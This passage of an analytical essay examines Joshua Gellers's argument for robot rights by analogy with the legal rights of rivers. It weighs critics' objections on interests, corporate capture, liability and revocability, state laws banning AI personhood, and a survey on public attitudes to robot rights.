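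Gellers considers the dog's mentality only as its owner perceives it. She can hear Fi-Do yelp when it runs into a wall, so she may have a better sense of its simulated sentience than of any aims it seems to have. Gellers does not assess the dog's autonomy. But Fi-Do seems to fall under his general rule that a robot with no responsibility separate from that of its programmers and users would be at most a moral patient, meaning something that people can wrong but that has no duties itself.

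The legal test comes last, and Gellers calls for an analysis of Fi-Do's capacity but does not supply one. On utility, he suggests that letting Fi-Do file a claim might deter burglars from stealing elderly people's robot companions, or inspire people to treat both robotic and living animals more humanely. Legislators or judges could then define any specific rights.

Gellers never says whether the burglar violated Fi-Do's rights. Under the framework, the dog's lack of feeling does not end the inquiry, and a court has other specified factors to consider. But the framework does not determine whether Fi-Do is a legal person, what rights it has or what remedy it should get. A claim by the dog would also seem to add little, because the woman is already a victim of theft, a court could order the burglar to return or replace the charger, and a legislature that wanted more deterrence could raise the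 penalty for robbing the elderly.

In Gellers's other example, a robot's own rights would matter more because its owner does the harm, so the owner's property rights don't protect it. A lonely person buys a sex robot called Pat, comes to love it, and one day hits it across the face on the subway, horrifying passengers, some of whom mistake it for a human being. Gellers suggests that making Pat a legal person could strengthen norms against domestic violence. Utility may favour protecting Pat, but it does not clearly favour personhood, because a legislature could ban violence against humanlike robots without making them persons, as Kate Darling's proposal for protective rules would allow.

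### Mental properties and toasters

Gellers wants to free legal personhood from tests of the mind, but judging capacity brings those tests back. He writes that capacity is often tied to autonomy, consciousness and rationality, and in Pat's case he would judge it by evidence of psychological and moral properties. A machine could still qualify on utility alone, so his conclusion that lacking a humanlike mind is not an automatic bar still holds. But a judge could count that lack against the machine, and would then face the problem Gellers raised, that nobody can verify consciousness.

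Gellers can reply that only the appearance of these properties matters. That avoids the need for verification, but a robot, unlike a river, has a manufacturer that decides how it appears and may have an interest in making it seem alive. Someone designed Fi-Do to yelp, and a company that wanted legal standing for its products, or customers too attached to switch them off, could make its robots yelp more.

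The other difficulty is where to stop extending rights. If built things belong to the environment and all matter can act, a toaster seems to have as good a claim as a robot. The philosopher Luciano Floridi treats morally significant entities as forms of information, so that any bit of information could be a moral patient. In an endnote, Gellers objects that this ethic is over-inclusive, creates conflicts of interest that seem intuitively wrong, and overlooks the meaningful relations among entities that we can recognise.

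Gellers therefore answers the toaster problem by arguing that people have relations with some robots that they do not have with toasters. He cites research in which people saw robot dogs as hybrids of artifact and living animal, with mental states and moral standing. In 2019, YouTube's algorithm removed videos of robots fighting on the ground that they showed animal cruelty.

This answer works for Fi-Do, but it does not distinguish robots from other machines. Someone may love an old car more than most people love any robot, while a welding robot in a factory may have nobody who cares about it, so the car has the better claim on the relational factors. Gellers's own ethic is also hardly narrower than Floridi's, since it includes every vulnerable body in an "open ecology", and he says it could support rights for any entity. Only the framework limits which entities qualify, and it has no thresholds.

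Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj offer a better answer by following the philosopher Benjamin Hale in separating three questions: whether a thing counts morally at all, what we must consider about it, and how much weight those considerations deserve. On this view, a toaster could count morally even if there is little about it that we must consider.

### Gellers's later work and his critics

Gellers has become more confident about rights for artifacts since the book. In *Earth system law and the legal status of non-humans in the Anthropocene* (2021), he again compared cases from Ecuador, Colombia and India, and concluded that both theory and practice support making natural and artificial nonhumans eligible for legal rights. He called this step integral to "socio-ecological justice". In the book, he had drawn only tentative conclusions from four cases in the same three countries, so his added confidence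 must come mainly from the theory. He has since announced that he wrote a chapter, "AI, Design, and More-than-Human Justice", for a handbook on AI ethics edited by David Gunkel. According to TEDxJacksonville, his TEDx talk presents rights for biological and artificial nonhumans as a continuation of the expansion of rights to marginalised human groups.

The book drew reviews in several fields. *Review of Joshua C. Gellers, Rights for Robots* (Chen, 2022) appeared in a constitutional law journal, and Kamil Mamak reviewed the book for a journal of engineering ethics. Mamak also discusses it in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* as an example of an environmental approach to the status of robots, though he cautions that this approach overlaps with others and is not a single theory.

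The most pointed criticism came in a 2024 exchange with Anna Puzio, a philosopher at the University of Twente. She had proposed an "eco-relational" robot ethics, arguing that human properties and actions are bound up with animals and technology from the start. She argued that ethicists should therefore rethink concepts such as autonomy and responsibility before asking about friendship or love with robots. Gellers replied that her approach was not ecological enough. He thought she should have begun with a whole ethical system, such as deep ecology, and that she had neglected earlier relational work, including his own.

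Puzio (2024), in *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, agreed that robot ethics should be ecologically sound but called the approach in Gellers's book "very vague". She could not see how anyone would put his combination of properties and relations into practice, and she noted that Beaumier had raised the same concern in a 2022 review. She also asked how the "us" in "properties-as-they-appear-to-us" could include nonhumans, as Gellers claimed. The Fi-Do example supports her main complaint, since Gellers applied the framework himself and did not reach a verdict.

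In their January 2026 article on xenobots, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj try to persuade environmental philosophers by using those philosophers' own criteria. A xenobot is a tiny living machine that researchers build from frog stem cells, using a design that a computer produced by simulated evolution. Xenobots can move, heal after damage and replicate. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj chose them as a "most likely" case, which should satisfy even a philosopher who grants moral standing only to living individuals with biological goals. They concede that xenobots cannot yet do useful work such as cleaning up pollution, so they base the machines' moral standing mainly on their being physical individuals that people can damage or destroy. They conclude that it is wrong to stop a xenobot from moving or replicating without a good reason.

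The xenobot example shows that a thing can be both designed and alive, which counts against any rule that excludes artifacts merely because people designed them. It gives much weaker support to the case for machines made of metal and plastic, and weaker still to the case for software. In earlier work from 2019, Hoły-Łuczaj argued that only physical artifacts are morally considerable, because nobody can damage the physical integrity of a digital one. Gellers's book covers software as well as robots, but a chatbot lacks the kind of body that the xenobot argument depends on.

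## Objections that the analogy does not reach artifacts

Gellers argues for robot rights by analogy with the legal rights of rivers. Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, denies that rivers hold rights. Other critics mostly don't dispute that rivers have rights, but argue that a machine with legal rights would be more like a company than a river.

### Whether anyone can wrong a river or a robot

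Kurki (2022), in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, opposes what he calls the "anything-goes" approach, which holds that a legislature can make anything a legal person. Some of its defenders say that anything the legal authorities call a right is a right. Kurki replies with an imaginary country whose corrupt rulers set up a legal person called the Great Spaghetti Monster, declare it a god and, as its representatives, keep the tax breaks for themselves. A judge in that country would have to work out what the law requires of people, but a scholar describing the law would not have to conclude that a monster holds rights.

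Other defenders point to companies, which are legal persons although nobody can see or touch them. Kurki thinks this argument relies on an ambiguity. If "company" means a bundle of rights and duties, it isn't a thing that holds rights. If it means a group of people acting together, then unlike a river, it resembles a human being in having aims and interests.

Kurki's own test distinguishes active legal persons, who make contracts and are held responsible for what they do, from passive ones, such as infants, whose rights other people exercise for them. A river has no intentions, so it cannot be an active legal person. It could be a passive one only if it can hold claim-rights, which are rights that correspond to a duty owed to the holder.

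1. A passive legal person must be able to hold claim-rights.
2. Only something with a stake in how its life goes, which others can therefore wrong, can hold claim-rights.
3. Only sentient beings have such a stake.
4. So a river cannot be a passive legal person.

Defenders of nature's rights dispute step 3. Kurki defends it partly by arguing that if maintaining oneself were enough for having interests, flames and hurricanes would have them. He also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Gasoline is good for a car because it helps the car run, but a car, unlike an animal, has no point of view from which one condition is better than another. Plants also lack a point of view, but we can explain why rain is good for a plant by referring only to the plant, while explaining what is good for an artifact always requires referring to somebody else's good.

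By this measure, an ordinary robot does worse than a tree. Charging the robot dog Fi-Do is good for it only in the sense that gasoline is good for a car, and it matters because of the woman who owns it. A robot does have clearer boundaries than a river. In *Where Nature's Rights Go Wrong*, Guim and Livermore (2021) point out that the interests of an aggregate, such as a species or an ecosystem, are hard to conceive of. A single robot avoids this difficulty, but it returns with a program running in thousands of copies.

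A sentient machine, if anyone built one, would pass Kurki's test, which no river ever will. A machine might also be able to act. Kurki discusses terra0, an art project that imagines a forest selling logging licences through automated contracts and using the money to buy itself. He writes that if anything is acting there, it is the algorithm or its programmers, not the forest. An AI system that can negotiate a contract is closer to active legal personhood than the Whanganui River is, though Kurki would also want it to have beliefs and intentions about its rights and duties. But making contracts is what companies do, so a river is a poor precedent for the rights a capable machine could most plausibly exercise.

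In *Nature and the Law*, Gellers cites Kurki as one side of an unsettled debate. He concludes that nature can have a place in the law, "theoretical objections notwithstanding", because legal systems have already given it one. He could give the same answer for robots. Kurki would call this deference to authority, but the argument still supports much of Gellers's case, because Kurki accepts that rights-of-nature laws are valid and that a legal fiction can be worth having. For example, an English court once treated the island of Minorca as part of London so that a wrongfully imprisoned man could get justice. The Uttarakhand judges also wrote of "a fictional personality" when they made the Ganges a legal person.

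However, a fiction would not give Gellers a law that protects a river for its own sake, and such protection is the main reason to prefer rivers to companies as a precedent. Kurki thinks the administrators of Te Awa Tupua owe their duties to the sentient beings that depend on the river. On this view, the equivalent for Fi-Do would be a trust for its owner's benefit.

Williams (2025), in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature*, responds to the objection more directly. He denies that the duties behind a right must rest on the right-holder's interests, and he argues that anyone who excludes ecosystems for lacking interests will also have to exclude many well-established right-holders. Gellers could adopt this reply, but it fits badly with his preference for the interest theory of rights. Adopting it would also make it harder for him to explain why a robot qualifies for rights and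 a toaster doesn't.

### Companies and their machines

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024) that the best analogy for robot rights is corporate rights, which in their view have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters. They warn that robot rights, once they influence the law, could "immunize from legal accountability" the AI that companies already use for surveillance. Birhane and van Dijk made a less specific complaint in *Robot Rights?* (2020), that debates about robot ethics are at best "First World philosophical musings".

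Birhane and colleagues contrast corporate rights with human rights. On his blog *Pluralistic*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) contrasts corporate rights with the rights of nature. For years he had accepted that showing empathy to software would train people to respect everything else. He changed his mind at a conference in Berkeley. Indigenous-led groups there described using the rights of nature against companies, and the author Michael Pollan then compared personhood for chatbots to personhood for corporations. Doctorow observes that the usual opponent in a rights-of-nature case is a company. He concludes that a chatbot is "definitely more like a corporation than it is like a watershed".

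He adds that rights for chatbots would take rights away from nature, because large language models use so much energy. This point is weaker, because granting legal status does not itself use energy, though honoring a right to be kept running would.

The strongest part of this objection concerns ownership. The people who speak for the Whanganui River do not work for the businesses that might pollute it. A commercial AI system usually belongs to the company that built it and earns money from it. If that company also spoke for the system in court, the system's right to free speech would in practice be another right for the company.

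However, rivers and companies become legal persons through the same kind of legal device. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, puts the case for AI on the same "formal track" as claims for corporations, animals and trees. A river differs from a company in who controls the legal person and for whose benefit, and a legislature can decide both.

Gellers could therefore reply that a robot should have a guardian independent of its maker. He could add that his own ethic, which favours rights that reduce injustice and inequality, counts against any right that mostly enriches a manufacturer. But a guardian needs power over the thing it guards. New Zealand gave Te Awa Tupua the Crown's parts of the riverbed. A robot's guardian would likewise have to be able to overrule the robot's owner or take the robot away, which might discourage companies from building many robots.

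### Who pays when a machine does harm

*Of, For, and By the People*, a 2017 article by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, argues that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" accountable for violating other people's rights outweighs the "highly precarious moral interests" that personhood might protect. Gellers instead reads the article as an argument from consciousness. His counterexample of the railroad company does not address the difficulty of accountability, because a railroad owns trains and money that a court can seize.

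The European Parliament had prompted the debate that year by asking the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots electronic persons responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman (2026) writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the victim, even though the car might own nothing. Corporate law already has trouble with people who use limited liability to avoid responsibility, and Chesterman thinks AI personhood would give similar protection to developers who build autonomy into their systems and then disclaim control.

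Gellers could avoid much of this by asking only for passive personhood. An infant has rights without having to answer for harm, and if a robot were in the same position, its manufacturer would remain fully liable. This fits the Fi-Do example, in which the robot has no duties. If a legislature wanted a robot to bear liability, it could first require the robot to have assets or insurance. Kurki suggests a comparable arrangement for the Whanganui, whose administrators could compensate flood victims out of Te Awa Tupua's funds.

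Even passive rights can obstruct accountability, though. If a robot had a right not to be dismantled, investigators might be unable to take it apart after it injured someone, and a right to privacy could keep its records from them. A rule against tormenting robots would not hinder an investigation in this way. The accountability objection is therefore strong against some rights and weak against others, which is compatible with Gellers's claim that some robots could be eligible for some rights.

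### Created persons and natural persons

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) are open to legal personhood for some future AI systems but think rivers are the wrong model for it. They distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, from natural persons, such as human beings, who have rights because of what they are. The law recognises natural persons rather than creating them, and this recognition brings basic rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery.

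Alexander and colleagues consider the legal person in a river case fictional. Like the blogger Thomas Basbøll, they say it is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. They reason that a legislature can create or abolish the legal person but cannot legislate the river into or out of existence.

Gellers cites lawsuits against ships, and American courts have also heard a case against 422 casks of wine. Alexander and colleagues argue that such suits give a court authority over property whose owner is absent or unknown, but give the property itself no legal standing.

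The difference between the two kinds of person matters most when a government wants to take personhood away. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a state may dissolve a corporation at its discretion but may not revoke a human being's fundamental rights. India's Supreme Court could suspend the personhood of the Ganges, but not that of Mohammed Salim, who brought the petition. A robot whose personhood was modelled on a river's could also lose it at the state's discretion.

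Gellers could accept all this and keep his legal conclusion, since he is willing to consider a form of personhood far more limited than a human's. The power to revoke that personhood would even reassure people worried about accountability, because a legislature that regretted granting it to a robot could undo the decision. But he could not then use the rivers to support the stronger claim, which he makes with Hoły-Łuczaj, that machines deserve moral consideration in their own right.

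He could also question how sharp the division is. Alexander and colleagues treat the two kinds of personhood as mutually exclusive. Kurki, who does not support Gellers on rivers, sees legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that can be held separately. Women in many countries gained theirs piece by piece, and no single reform turned them from non-persons into persons. On that account, a legislature could give a machine one or two of these rights without deciding which kind of person it was, or whether it was a person at all.

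### What the law could, must and should do

Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now. The river precedent is relevant mainly to whether they could. Chesterman mentions a river in New Zealand, temples in India and Ecuador's ecosystem when he argues that states can give personality to things that aren't groups of people. He sees little doubt that a state could do the same for AI, and thinks other states would probably recognise its decision.

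A duty to recognise AI as a person would need what Chesterman calls an inherent ground, meaning that the AI deserves personhood because of its moral worth. The river cases don't provide this ground for machines. The Colombian judges, for example, relied on the value of nature and on the communities living along the Atrato.

Whether the law should recognise AI as a person depends largely on whether doing so would be useful, which is close to what Gellers calls societal need. In New Zealand, for example, personhood settled a long dispute over who owned the Whanganui River. Chesterman doubts that AI presents a problem that only personhood can solve. American law already lets software conclude contracts on people's behalf without treating it as a person. He would rather impose strict oversight duties and require developers to set aside money for possible harms. If a separate legal entity were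 useful, someone could set up an ordinary company around the AI system. He allows that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every domain, might require a rethink.

In his book, Gellers mostly argues about what the law could do, and the legal rights granted to rivers support that argument. To show that a legislature should act, he would need an example of a machine whose legal status would solve a problem that a company, a trust or a criminal penalty could not, and neither Fi-Do nor Pat is a convincing one.

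### State laws against personhood

Some American legislators have taken the analogy seriously enough to legislate against personhood for both nature and AI. In 2022 Idaho enacted House Bill 647, which denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, thought the state needed to set limits in advance because of permissive readings of legal personhood. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for a long list of things, including the environment and AI.

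These statutes support Chesterman's view that the law could make AI a legal person, since legislatures would have little reason to forbid something impossible. They are also precedents against recognition. An advocate can cite New Zealand as proof that legislatures can recognise nonhumans, but other legislatures have refused to, and in Idaho and Utah that refusal is binding law.

Legislators' reasons for refusing AI personhood do not depend on the mind either. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a *California Law Review* article based on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, traces the refusal to genetics. Some states had already declared embryos to be persons, and legislators applied the same genetic test to AI. Embryos, like rivers, lack humanlike minds. The test is therefore consistent with Gellers's claim that the law does not always require a mind, but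 it excludes robots and contradicts his hope that social relations or usefulness could be enough.

The bans may also be narrower than they look. Using a database of rights-of-nature measures up to 2022, Gellers reports 260 approved initiatives that gave nature rights directly and only 47 that used legal personhood. Idaho's law would clearly rule out an ordinance like Tamaqua's, which called ecosystems persons, but a ban on "personhood" might not stop a legislature from giving a robot a single right without calling it a person. Refusal is not limited to Idaho and Utah, since authorities had rejected or overturned nearly a quarter of the personhood initiatives in the database.

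### An experiment on public opinion

The river example seems to affect public opinion, which may influence what legislators do next. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,270 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated 11 rights for future AI or robots on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a range of −2 to +2. Each participant then read one of four randomly assigned sets of cards and rated the rights again. One set described nonhuman right-holders, including the Whanganui River and corporations. The other three explained that legal persons need not be human, that scholars disagree about the requirements for legal personhood, or that women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people.

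At the start, participants opposed every right except protection from cruelty, which had an average score of 0.17. They most strongly opposed letting machines own assets (−0.98) and giving them a right to life (−0.96). The cards about nonhumans changed the most participants' minds.

| Cards | Participants | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonhuman right-holders | 306 | 0.44 |
| Legal persons need not be human | 296 | 0.28 |
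| Scholars disagree on requirements | 286 | 0.14 |
| Limited rights of some humans | 382 | 0.13 |

Hedges' g measures a change relative to how widely people's answers vary, and 0.44 is a moderate effect. On the scale itself, the nonhuman cards raised support by about 0.41 points after a minute or two of reading. Across all four groups, no right went from average disagreement to average agreement, although about 17% of the participants who had been opposed overall became favourable.

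The experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the river, because the same cards also described corporations. The largest shifts were for the rights to sue and be sued, to make contracts and to hold assets. Lima and colleagues note that the cards presented suing and contracting as things corporations can do, so many participants may have been reasoning from the example of corporations. Support for protection from cruelty, the right on the list most like a river's protection from harm, did not rise significantly. Lima and colleagues suggest that this support was already too high to rise much, but it averaged only 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2.

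Participants also answered similar questions before and after receiving one-sided information, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Lima and colleagues consider this bias minimal because opinions moved consistently in one direction, but such guessing would also produce that pattern. The comparison between sets of cards is better evidence, since every group had the same opportunity to guess and the nonhuman examples still had over three times the effect of the human ones.

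In a second survey, 164 people chosen to match the American population by gender, age and region ranked the rights in a similar order. Neither survey tested whether the changes lasted, and both took place before chatbots were widely used. The results show that the analogy persuades some people, at least briefly, but not that it is sound.
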